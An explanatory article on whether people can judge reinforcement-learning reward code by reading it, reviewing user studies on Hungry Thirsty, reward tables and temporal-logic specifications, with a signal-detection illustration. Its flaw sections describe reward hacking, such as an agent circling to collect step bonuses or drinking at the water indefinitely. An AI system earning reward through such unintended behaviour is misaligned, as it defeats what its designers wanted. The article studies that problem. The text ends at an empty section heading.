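# Whether human reviewers can spot flaws in readable reward code before training

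## What a reviewer of reward code has to judge

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and takes an action, and a *reward function* assigns a number to what happened. Engineers use this method for tasks where they can recognize success but cannot easily specify the movements that produce it, such as turning an object over with a robot hand. They write the reward function, and a learning algorithm searches for behavior that scores well under it.

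Many reward functions are short, readable programs, called *reward code* here. Someone can review this code before training, the way programmers review each other's changes before putting them into use. The reviewer has to judge what behavior training will produce from the code, as well as whether it runs, because a reward function matters only through that behavior.

### Policies, returns and optimal behavior

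A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Given a state, it assigns a probability to each available action. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from one attempt, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the agent receives r₁ after its first action, r₂ after its second and so on, the return is

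G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps further off adds about 0.37 to the return. With γ = 0.8 it adds about two ten-billionths, and the agent has practically no reason to work toward it.

Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can produce a good trajectory on one attempt and a poor one on the next. Learning algorithms therefore try to maximize the *expected* return, which is the average return over the trajectories a policy can produce. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes maximizing expected return as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. A policy that reaches a high reward may still have a low return if it takes many bad steps to get there, and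 a small reward may add a lot to the return if the agent can collect it hundreds of times.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward function and the discount factor as a pair because both are needed to determine which of two trajectories has the higher return. A reviewer given the code without the discount factor therefore has only part of the specification.

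The designer normally has a separate measure of success, the *task metric*, such as whether the robot delivered the parcel. Using it directly as the reward is often impractical. As *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) explains, the metric tends to be *sparse*, with a value of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that starts out acting at random may never succeed, and then it has nothing to learn from. So designers add *shaping*, which is extra reward for intermediate progress. Shaping speeds up learning, but it also changes what the agent is maximizing, so the new optimal policy may differ from the old one. A reward function is *valid* if its optimal policy does as well on the task metric as any policy could.

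### What reward code looks like

The function below is a shortened version of one in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). A language model wrote the original for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation.

```python
def reward(angle_error, finger_gap, spin_speed):
    rotation = exp(-30 * angle_error)
    closeness = exp(-10 * finger_gap)
    if spin_speed > 0.5:
        spin_penalty = exp(-5 * (spin_speed - 0.5))
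    else:
        spin_penalty = 0
    return 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * spin_penalty
```

The last line is a weighted sum. The `rotation` term equals 1 when the object exactly matches the target orientation and drops steeply as the error grows. The `closeness` term equals 1 when the gap between the nearest fingertip and the object is zero. The `spin_penalty` term has a minus sign and applies only when the object turns faster than 0.5. The multipliers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 set how much each weighted term matters.

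Such code is easy to read because it has only a handful of lines, its variables have English names, and the designer's priorities appear as three numbers in one place. A reader can calculate the reward for a single moment, which is 0.8 for a still, correctly turned object with a fingertip on it and about 0.3 if the fingertip is there but the object faces the wrong way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that automate reward design, reports that most reward functions written in Python are weighted sums and that later rounds of revision mainly adjust the coefficients. A reader who has understood the first version of a function will therefore often find the same terms with new weights in the fifth.

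A reward function computes the reward for a single moment. The optimal policy depends on the sum of rewards over whole trajectories, and no line of the function computes that sum.

### Who writes it, and when a person could read it

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes how people still write a good deal of reward code by hand, mostly by trial and error. In applied projects, the person who writes the code is often not the person who knows the task. Muslimani and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a collaboration between a domain expert, who knows what good driving or a good chemical process looks like, and a reinforcement-learning practitioner, who has to turn the expert's preferences into terms and weights.

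Since 2023, language models have taken over much of the drafting of reward code. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and their system, Eureka, produced reward functions that beat expert-written ones on 83 percent of 29 tasks. Eureka had one advantage in this comparison, because it could test hundreds of candidates against the task metric before submitting one. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) list several later systems that also output human-readable reward code, and report that the average candidate fails in their own experiments. Graders, the programs that score a language model's answers during its training, are also reward code.

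Eureka works in a loop. The language model writes 16 candidate reward programs. The system trains a policy under each one that runs, scores every policy on the task metric and keeps the best reward function. It then prompts the model for 16 revisions, supplying that function and a summary of how the value of each term changed during training. The search ends after five rounds, and the whole procedure runs five times from scratch. Later systems change parts of this loop. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges earlier attempts in a search tree, so the model can return to a promising branch instead of always building on the current best one. *MLREF* (2026) evolves a pool of reusable reward modules instead of whole functions. *R^2E* (2026) divides the work among specialized roles and follows a schedule that moves from broad exploration to refinement. Cardenoso and Caarls replace the hand-made task metric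 with measures that the language model derives from a text description.

Human review would fit most naturally between writing the reward code and training on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the loop into five stages (generation, verification, policy training, evaluation and selection), and the verification stage exists because training a policy on every candidate reward function takes a lot of compute. Programs currently do the verification, some by looking for coding errors and others by checking candidates against stored trajectories. Candidates that pass can still lead to very different policies. In one round of Eureka on a simulated button-pressing task, all eight candidates passed verification, but the best led to a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time and the worst to one that never succeeded. To be useful, a human reviewer would have to detect some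 of that difference by reading the code.

The number of programs makes it hard to review them all. With sixteen programs a round, five rounds and five runs, the search can produce up to 400 programs for one task, which would take a person more than 33 hours to read at five minutes each. It is more realistic to read only the function that the search returns, before a long final training run or a trial on real hardware. By then the function has already led to a policy with a good score, so the reviewer is looking for faults that are not reflected in the score.

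The alternative to reading reward code is to train a policy and watch what it does. Muslimani and colleagues list the drawbacks: training takes computing time, designers can end up tailoring the reward to one algorithm or one version of the environment, and the method evaluates only the finished policy, not how the agent behaves as it learns. Reading requires less computing. To test whether it finds the same faults, researchers need a task small enough that they can establish which reward functions are sound.

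### Hungry Thirsty

Much of the evidence about human readers comes from one such task, a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto introduced it in 2009, and Booth and colleagues modified it for their study of how experts design rewards. The agent is on a 4 × 4 grid (6 × 6 in a harder version), where walls block some moves. Food is in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink, and an episode lasts 200 steps.

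The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The rules imply that the best policy is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise go to the food and eat.

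The reward function in this domain ignores the agent's location. It consists of four numbers, written [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Not hungry** | c | d |

The task metric in this notation is [0, 0, 1, 1]. It would be hard to make reward code shorter or plainer, but the four numbers don't affect the return equally. A thirsty agent cannot eat, so the state "not hungry but thirsty" can last only one step, when the agent becomes thirsty just as it eats. The reward for that state, c, therefore rarely enters the return. The reward for being hungry but not thirsty, b, can enter it on almost every step, because an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is in that state nearly all the time.

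These facts can make a good reward function look odd. In a version of the task without a time limit, Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the reward function [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] performed best. It gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty, and a reviewer who considered only which state is better would probably object.

The gridworld is small enough to check reviewers' opinions against a definite answer. Booth and colleagues used value iteration, a standard method for calculating a near-optimal policy when the rules of the environment are known, to find the best policy under each participant's reward function. They then compared that policy's score on the task metric with the score of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. If the scores matched, the function was valid for that placement of food and water.

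### Four kinds of flaw

**The code does not compute what its author meant.** For example, the spin penalty in the robot-hand function should discourage fast spinning, but it is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks as the object spins faster: about 0.61 at a speed of 0.6, 0.08 at 1.0 and less than 0.01 at 1.5. The formula is unchanged from the original, where the variable is named `angular_velocity_penalty`, and a reader who trusts that name will pass over the line. Ma and colleagues print this term as an example of how their search improves reward code, which suggests that training can produce a good result even when a term is wrong.

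Other errors of this kind are mismatches between the code and the environment. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined reward functions that a language model wrote for MiniGrid, a set of gridworld puzzles in which numbers stand for actions such as turning, picking up and opening. Some functions used the wrong numbers for actions, so a bonus meant for one action went to another. Others relied on data fields that the documentation did not list. When the prompt described the interface completely, every function passed an automated check for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers. To catch such errors, a reviewer needs to know the programming language, what each variable in the environment measures and in what units, and which number stands for which action.

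Reward code can be correct and still have an optimal policy that is not the intended behavior. One participant in the study by Booth and colleagues submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] for Hungry Thirsty. The numbers look reasonable because they give the worst penalty for being hungry and thirsty and the highest reward for being neither, but the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. Drinking there earns 0.3 on most steps, while an agent that goes to the food may become thirsty and then get −1 on every step back to the water.

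Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a puzzle where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent accumulated reward by walking in circles and solved the puzzle in about 5 percent of attempts. With their discount factor of 0.99, endless forward steps are worth up to 2 points in total, a figure that does not appear in the code. Earning high reward through behavior the designer did not want is called *reward hacking*. Watching a trained agent is not enough to tell whether circling was optimal or the algorithm just got stuck on it.

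One form of shaping is guaranteed to avoid the danger. The designer assigns every state s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Over an endless trajectory these added terms cancel, apart from a constant fixed by the starting state, so they cannot change which policy is best. Wang and colleagues note that the functions in their study did not have to take this form. For shaping without that guarantee, a reviewer has to know the discount factor, the length of an episode and the rules of the environment well enough to find the trajectory with the highest total reward, even if the designer never imagined it.

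**The same reward function can have the right optimal policy in some settings and the wrong one in others.** Another participant chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found it valid when food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, the optimal policy keeps the agent hungry but not thirsty, collecting 0.5 per step. The policy changes because a longer walk from water to food makes the agent more likely to arrive thirsty and unable to eat. On the 4 × 4 grid, the shortest route between food and water takes 3 steps in the easiest placement, and an agent that has just drunk completes it without becoming thirsty about 73 percent of the time. In the hardest placement, the route takes 9 steps and the figure falls to about 39 percent.

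None of the four numbers represents distance. A reviewer who pictures one layout, probably a convenient one, will approve this function and be correct about that layout. To find the flaw, the reviewer has to list the settings the agent will have to work in (Hungry Thirsty has 12 placements of food and water) and judge the function separately for each, or at least for the extremes.

**The reward's optimum is right, but the algorithm does not learn it.** Sparse rewards are the clearest cases. Wang and colleagues trained agents on a larger version of the key-and-door puzzle, using the environment's own reward for solving it. After 3,000 episodes, the agents succeeded in 2.3 percent of attempts. The same algorithm reached 100 percent with bonuses that a person had written and tuned. A reviewer who checked only which behavior earns the sparse reward would have found nothing to correct.

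Even a reward function that gives a reward on nearly every step can fail in this way. Booth and colleagues tested [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which is valid in the easier placements of Hungry Thirsty, with two widely used learning algorithms, DDQN and A2C. Over 5,000 training episodes, the DDQN agents were not hungry for an average of 232,055 steps, or about 46 of the 200 steps in each episode. The A2C agents were not hungry for only 107 steps in all of training. Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 more runs of each algorithm and again found a significant difference. Both algorithms used the same reward function, so a single verdict on that function could not have been right for both. To predict this kind of failure, a reviewer would need to know the *learning context*, meaning the algorithm, its settings and the training environment. They would also need experience of how well that algorithm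 learns from rewards of a given size and frequency.

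## How accurately people judge reward functions by reading them

Muslimani and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty to test whether reinforcement-learning practitioners could pick the better of two reward functions without seeing training results. This task is close to what a code reviewer does. The practitioners chose correctly about two-thirds of the time.

### Choosing the better of two functions

Eleven people took part in sessions of about 90 minutes. All had done research in reinforcement learning, and three had used it professionally. They read a description of the gridworld and took a short quiz on its rules, and all but two played the game themselves. They then had to imagine working with a domain expert who had ranked 12 recorded trajectories from best to worst, though the researchers had derived the ranking from the task metric. Participants could watch a video clip of each trajectory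 and return to the ranking at any time.

For each choice, a participant saw two reward functions, each a list of four numbers, and picked the one that better reflected the expert's preferences. In the condition that tested reading alone, participants got no other help. Each participant made four such choices, from a pool of 12 pairs.

A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that function did better on the task metric, both at the end of training and over the whole of it. Muslimani and colleagues determined this by training agents with three learning algorithms and many combinations of settings, then averaging the results. Because the comparison was relative, a function could be the correct choice without being valid. Agents trained on the better functions were not hungry for an average of 30 to 52 of the 200 steps, and results varied widely between agents. Under the best possible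 policy, an agent is not hungry for about 96 steps in the layout for which Muslimani and colleagues calculated it.

Participants chose correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Six of the eleven did no better than chance. The four choices took a mean of 660.88 (presumably seconds, or about eleven minutes). Taking longer did not seem to help. Six participants spent more time on these choices than on those where they also saw a score for how well each function matched the expert's ranking, yet they chose less accurately.

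Participants P1, P2 and P3 got every choice right, but P2 still wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen." P8 thought the trajectories contained all the information needed to decide, but that working through them on paper would be hard and slow.

With four choices per person, individual scores are noisy. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time on average will get two or fewer out of four about 44 percent of the time, so the figure of 55 percent adds little to the average. The perfect scores are more informative. A guesser gets all four right once in 16 attempts, and the chance that three or more of eleven guessers would do so is about 3 percent, so probably only some of these practitioners could do the task. The average is also uncertain. If the 44 choices were independent, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 51 to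 79 percent.

The 65 percent figure may understate how well the same people would do on an ordinary pair, because Muslimani and colleagues deliberately included known sources of confusion. They picked pairs that differed in magnitude, scale or range, and functions that rank the four states by how good each looks at a single moment. The functions were ones that practitioners had written in the earlier study by Booth and colleagues, along with rescaled versions.

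The pairs were easy in another respect. In 11 of the 12, agents trained on the worse function failed almost completely, spending fewer than two of 200 steps without hunger. One pair, [−5.0, 0, 3.25, 5.0] and [−5.0, 1.5, 3.25, 5.0], differs only in the second number, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. Yet agents averaged about 32 steps without hunger under the first function and about 1 under the second. The function with the lower second number is better in all 12 pairs, so a reader who knew this could have scored 100 percent by comparing only that number.

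People with research experience often failed to see which of two reward functions would make an agent starve, even though they knew the rules and had only eight numbers to compare. This result does not give a detection rate for code review, because one of the two functions was always better, while a reviewer usually has to decide whether a single function is good enough.

### Matching a reward table to a video

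A study of people without AI expertise seems to suggest the opposite. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked 15 people recruited online to predict behavior from a reward function. The participants were right 91 percent of the time.

The study used three small tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and keep its battery charged. Six or seven true-or-false facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase," described the state of each task. The reward function was a table with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. When the robot acted, it earned that action's score for every fact that was true at the time. In one example, it got 50 points for choosing to exit the task while holding the suitcase.

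Participants first watched a demonstration in which the points for each action went into a running total. They then saw a reward table and three videos, and chose the video that best fitted the table. The same people did the task with goals, which are lists of facts that the robot has to make true. They chose correctly 93 percent of the time with goals, which works out at 42 of 45 answers (15 people with three tasks each), against 41 for rewards. Rani and colleagues found no significant difference in time or mental workload either, though 80 percent of participants said that rewards were more challenging than goals.

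The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation for the newcomers' better results than greater skill at reading reward functions. The worlds in this study were deterministic, so an action always had the same result and a participant could follow one chain of events from start to finish. In Hungry Thirsty, the agent becomes thirsty at random, so a reader has to compare averages over many possible trajectories.

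The agents in the study by Rani and colleagues also could not get stuck in loops, so no participant had to spot a small reward that an agent could collect repeatedly. In Hungry Thirsty, an agent can collect such a reward by staying at the water.

Most importantly, the right answer was among the videos shown. Participants could calculate the total for each video and choose the highest, without having to imagine any other behavior. A reviewer of reward code has no such list to choose from, and a set of three videos can reveal reward hacking only if someone has already included an example of it. The tables were also correct by design, so no participant had to notice a faulty reward function.

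Rani and colleagues gave a different group of 15 people the reverse task, which was to watch a video of a behavior and fill in a reward table that would produce it. The researchers computed the best policy under each table and compared it with the video. About 47 percent of the tables were correct, compared with 91 percent accuracy among the people who chose from three videos. Only 18 percent of goals were correct, mainly because participants listed facts that were true during the behavior but no longer true at the end. Writing a table and reading one are different skills, but the gap suggests that much of the 91 percent accuracy depended on being able to see the candidate videos.

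Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that they may not hold for larger or less predictable tasks. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that people with little training can understand a table of scores and apply it to a given trajectory.

### Understanding the weights and foreseeing the behavior

A person can know exactly what a reward function gives points for and still not know how an agent will act on it. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) proposed four tests to measure these two kinds of knowledge separately. The tests were for linear reward functions, the weighted sums that make up most reward code.

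- *Free response.* People explain in their own words how the robot makes decisions. Researchers turn each answer into a set that contains the quantities the person mentioned and their order of importance. The score is the number of items this set shares with the true set, divided by the number of different items in the two sets together.
- *Feature selection.* People pick the relevant quantities from a list that includes some irrelevant ones, and give each a weight. The scoring is the same.
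- *Preference.* People choose the best of several trajectories, and the score is the share of correct choices.
- *Best demonstration.* People produce the trajectory that they think is optimal. If the best possible return is R\* and the person's trajectory has return R, the score is 1 − (R\* − R)/R\*.

Suppose a robot's reward depends on speed and energy use, with speed more important. The true set is then speed, energy, and "speed outranks energy." A person who answers speed, safety, and "speed outranks safety" shares one of the five distinct items across the two sets and scores 0.2. In the demonstration test, someone who finds a trajectory worth 6 when the best is worth 10 scores 0.6.

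The free-response and feature-selection tests measure knowledge of the weights, while the preference and demonstration tests measure knowledge of the behavior. Rani and colleagues' video task is a preference test. Reviewing reward code before training is more like the demonstration test, because the reviewer has to work out the best trajectory. Sanneman and Shah warned that people who understand every feature and weight may still be unable to work out an optimal plan from them.

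The experiment that followed, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compared ways of explaining reward functions of differing complexity. People understood functions with more features less well and reported a higher workload. Showing them the reward function directly was effective at every level of complexity. This is encouraging for code review, because the 2021 plan had predicted that demonstrations of behavior would work better than weights in complex settings. Combining features into broader concepts was the second most effective approach, and it also reduced the workload for complex functions.

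These results imply that each extra term makes reward code harder to understand. Hungry Thirsty, with its four numbers, is among the easier reward functions to read. But the experiment compared explanations with one another, so it did not measure how many faults people would find in a function they understood reasonably well.

Some evidence also suggests that a breakdown of the reward into its parts may not be enough for people to follow an agent's behavior. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people without expertise watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars that split the agent's predicted future reward by type, some saw maps of what the agent was paying attention to, and others saw both or neither. Those who saw both did significantly better than those who saw neither on a test of how well they understood the agent, but neither aid was enough alone.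 The participants could watch a trained agent, which reviewers of new reward code cannot do.

### Checking rules against every behavior they allow

Researchers who work on formal specifications have run a more demanding test of reading. A formal specification is a set of rules in logical notation that an autonomous system must satisfy. For example, it might require a robot to stay at least two squares from any opponent at every step and to reach a flag within the first 30 steps. *Signal temporal logic*, or STL, is a language for writing such rules. Its advocates often describe it as easy to interpret because the formulas are short and every symbol has a definite meaning. Reward code looks readable for much the same reasons.

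In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested that claim on 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a grid-based capture-the-flag game and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan that satisfied it would lose. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers.

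Participants got 45 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would average 33 percent, but half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would average 50 percent.

Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which participants accepted a flawed specification. Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right, and the effect was large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Reviewers of reward code could easily make the same mistake by imagining the intended behavior, seeing that it earns a high reward, and not asking whether another behavior earns more.

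Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English text but were no more accurate with it. They also did not make significantly more errors on longer or more deeply nested specifications, though all the specifications were fairly short. People who knew formal methods were somewhat more accurate. However, the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. If reviewers of reward code are like them, a team cannot use an expert's confidence to decide which approvals to trust.

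Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed data from an experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which people with some training in a related logic judged whether a single trajectory satisfied a formula. Those participants were right more often, but the comparison is loose because they had more relevant training and only two answers to choose from. Still, the result fits the contrast between the video task and Hungry Thirsty. People seem to be better at checking a single trajectory than at judging everything a set of rules permits.

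In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples helps people judge specifications more accurately. Their 55 participants, playing a similar game, judged whether each specification was valid or invalid, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. One group only read the specifications. Two other groups had to draw trajectories before answering, either three that satisfied the specification and won the game, or one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these two groups, a program checked that each trajectory satisfied the specification.

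| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing trajectories, no check | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing trajectories, with check | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent and did not differ significantly between the groups, although the extra work roughly doubled the time people spent. These figures exclude eight people who, by the researchers' criteria, had given up.

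The trajectories participants drew help explain why. When a specification was valid, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it. When it was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have done so. Drawing three winning plans shows that someone can follow the rules, but not whether the rules also allow a losing plan. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and checking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues propose training people to look for plans that follow the rules but still lose, and having software generate them.

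In this experiment, participants were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones. The bias toward approval in the earlier study may therefore depend on its materials or answer choices, and it is too early to assume that reviewers of reward code have the same bias.

Specifications and reward functions also differ in ways that make it hard to predict which is easier to review. Logical notation is unfamiliar to most people, while reward code uses ordinary arithmetic and English variable names. But a specification only divides plans into permitted and forbidden ones, while a reward function ranks them, and changing one weight can change which plan ranks highest.

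### What 65 percent would mean for a pass-or-fail review

A direct test would mix reward programs containing planted flaws with sound ones, then count how many flaws reviewers find and how many sound programs they reject. None of the studies above did this. The specification experiments come closest because they mixed valid and invalid cases, but their participants were not reading reward code. Work on checking robots by hand has concentrated on behavior. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes four kinds of human check, none of which involves reading reward code: people compare two trajectories, score one trajectory step by step, watch a running robot and take over when necessary, or judge whether a simulated run has the same outcome as a real one.

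Without a direct trial, we can use signal-detection theory, a standard model of how people make uncertain judgments, to estimate what the Hungry Thirsty result would imply for a reviewer who sees one function at a time. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement.

In this model, reading a function leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Flawed functions arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the levels overlap. In the equal-variance version, suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of function, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell the two kinds apart.

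In a paired choice, the reviewer picks the function that seems less suspicious. The probability of being right is

P = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For P = 0.65, d′ is about 0.55, which means that the two distributions overlap heavily.

In a pass-or-fail review, the reviewer has to set a threshold and reject every function above it. If that threshold leads the reviewer to reject 20 percent of sound functions, the model implies that they catch about 38 percent of flawed ones. Given 1,000 functions, half of them flawed, the reviewer would approve 400 of the 500 sound ones and about 308 of the 500 flawed ones. About 44 percent of the approved functions would be flawed, compared with 50 percent before the review.

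A stricter reviewer catches more flaws but throws away more good work:

| Sound functions rejected | Flawed functions caught | Flawed share of approved functions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 20% | 38% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 37% |

The calculation depends on several assumptions besides the shape of the distributions. It counts the worse function in each pair as flawed and the better one as sound, although some of the better functions led to mediocre policies. It assumes that people judge a function as well alone as they do next to an alternative, which probably overstates their accuracy, since a side-by-side comparison draws attention to the number that differs. The 20 percent false-alarm rate and the even split between flawed and sound functions are round figures chosen for the example. The calculation also treats eleven people as one average reviewer. If three of them could tell the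 functions apart and most of the others were guessing, the choice of reviewer would matter more than anything else in the calculation.

The small sample adds further uncertainty. The confidence interval for paired choices runs from 51 to 79 percent. If the false-alarm rate is the same and half of the functions are flawed, about 50 percent of approved functions would be flawed at the low end of that interval, so the review would achieve nothing. At the high end, about 32 percent would be flawed.

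Under this model, the 65 percent in Hungry Thirsty is not equivalent to the 65 percent that Hurley and colleagues found for specifications. Their participants made pass-or-fail judgments, which are harder than paired choices because there is nothing to compare with. A reader with a d′ of 0.55 and no bias toward approving or rejecting would get only about 61 percent of pass-or-fail judgments right.

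The chance that an approved function is flawed depends heavily on how many functions were flawed before review. With the same reviewer and a 20 percent false-alarm rate, if 80 percent of the incoming functions are flawed, about 76 percent of the approved ones are too. A language model's raw output could be this flawed, since Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average candidate fails. If only 10 percent are flawed, as might be the case after a good automated search, about 8 percent of the approved functions are flawed, and that figure is low mostly because of the search.

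## What experts get wrong when they judge terms one at a time

When practitioners compared reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, they were wrong about a third of the time, but their choices show little about how they reasoned. Booth and colleagues got better evidence of that by having 30 people think aloud while writing reward functions for the same gridworld. Most participants decided how good each state was and gave it a reward to match. Few talked about how rewards accumulate over an episode, and just over half submitted a function that was invalid for some placements of food and water.

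### Writing reward functions under observation

The participants, from four US research universities, were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students doing research and one postdoctoral researcher. Booth and colleagues counted people as experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning, had used it in their research, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Some may therefore have had little practice designing rewards.

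Each participant had an hour and received $40. They used a Jupyter notebook, a document that can run code, to set the four rewards and choose a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor. Then they trained an agent and looked at plots of the task metric and the return for each episode, along with a map of where on the grid the agent spent its time. Participants had to train at least three agents, but training the same one three times counted. In the researchers' own tests, agents that used neural networks took between 3 and 11 minutes to train, which limited how many ideas a person could try.

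Five minutes before the end, participants submitted the combination they thought best. Booth and colleagues promised to train an agent on each submission and to pay another $10 to anyone whose agent ranked in the top ten for cumulative performance on the task metric. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 the 4 × 4 version.

Most practitioners design rewards by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 people who had recently designed a reward function, and 92 percent had refined their latest one this way. Eighteen had judged it by watching the finished agent, and only two had scored example trajectories. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, by Booth's coauthor Knox, looked at eight papers on self-driving cars whose teams had explained their process by email, and all eight teams had used trial and error.

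### Checking the submissions by calculation

An agent can perform badly for reasons unrelated to its reward function, such as too little training. To rule these out, Booth and colleagues tested validity by value iteration instead of by training. The method starts with a guess at the value of every state, meaning the expected return from that state onward. (A state here is a location plus whether the agent is hungry and thirsty.) It then repeatedly updates each value by assuming that the agent takes the best available action:

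V(s) ← maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)]

Here a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over chance events, such as becoming thirsty. Once the values have almost stopped changing, the policy that picks the best action in every state is close to optimal.

Participants had to write a reward function that would work for every placement of food and water. For each placement, the researchers produced one policy using the task metric as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, and another using the participant's own rewards and discount factor. They ran both policies for 100 episodes and required the average scores on the task metric to match.

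In principle, a reader could use the four numbers, the discount factor and the rules of the gridworld to predict a failure on this test before training.

| Grid | Participants | Valid in adjacent corners | Valid in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

With so few participants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 47 percent figure runs from about 30 to 64 percent. The gap between easy and hard layouts is still clear, and it is wider on the larger grid, where food and water can be 16 steps apart.

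Trial and error could easily miss this kind of failure. The notebook placed food and water at random for each new agent, and only 4 of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners. Someone who tested a function on one agent therefore had a two-in-three chance of not seeing that layout.

People may also find it easier to think about one layout at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants used sliders to set reward weights for several gridworlds, either separately for each one or jointly for all of them. An algorithm then inferred a common reward function from the separate ones. Designing separately took less time and led to lower *regret*, meaning the resulting behavior came closer to the best possible. Regret was still lower with separate design when the algorithm also processed the jointly designed function. The study tested writing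 reward functions rather than reviewing them, but a reviewer could likewise check an easy layout and a hard one separately before approving a function for both.

### Unneeded shaping and abandoned drafts

All 30 participants could have avoided these failures by copying the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97 percent of them added shaping. The metric is valid in every placement by definition, and according to Booth and colleagues, every available algorithm could learn from it.

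They had some reason to do so, since shaping often speeds up learning in this gridworld and the bonus depended on cumulative performance. But shaping did not always help. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 of the functions participants had tried, the plain task metric was best for two of the four algorithms.

Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two people kept their first. About half identified a specific error at least once before making a change. Participants also guessed at values. P28, for example, gave −1 to the worst state and 1 to the best, chose −0.25 for being hungry but not thirsty, and said of the remaining state, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

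To find out whether participants had submitted the best function they tried, the researchers trained agents on every function each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They looked for functions that beat the person's final choice by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, under at least one algorithm. They found one for 15 of the 22 people (68 percent) who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier placements. P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which led DDQN agents to spend about 28 steps per episode without hunger. P20 then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], and DDQN agents trained on it averaged about one step without hunger every five episodes.

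Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because a participant may have tuned the function to a particular algorithm or settings. The 68 percent figure comes from an easy test, since the rejected function had to do better under only one algorithm, possibly one the participant never used. When the researchers averaged performance over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 people (46 percent) had rejected a better function. Even by that measure, the final version is often not the best draft, so a reviewer has good reason to ask what else the author tried.

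### Ranking states by how good they seem

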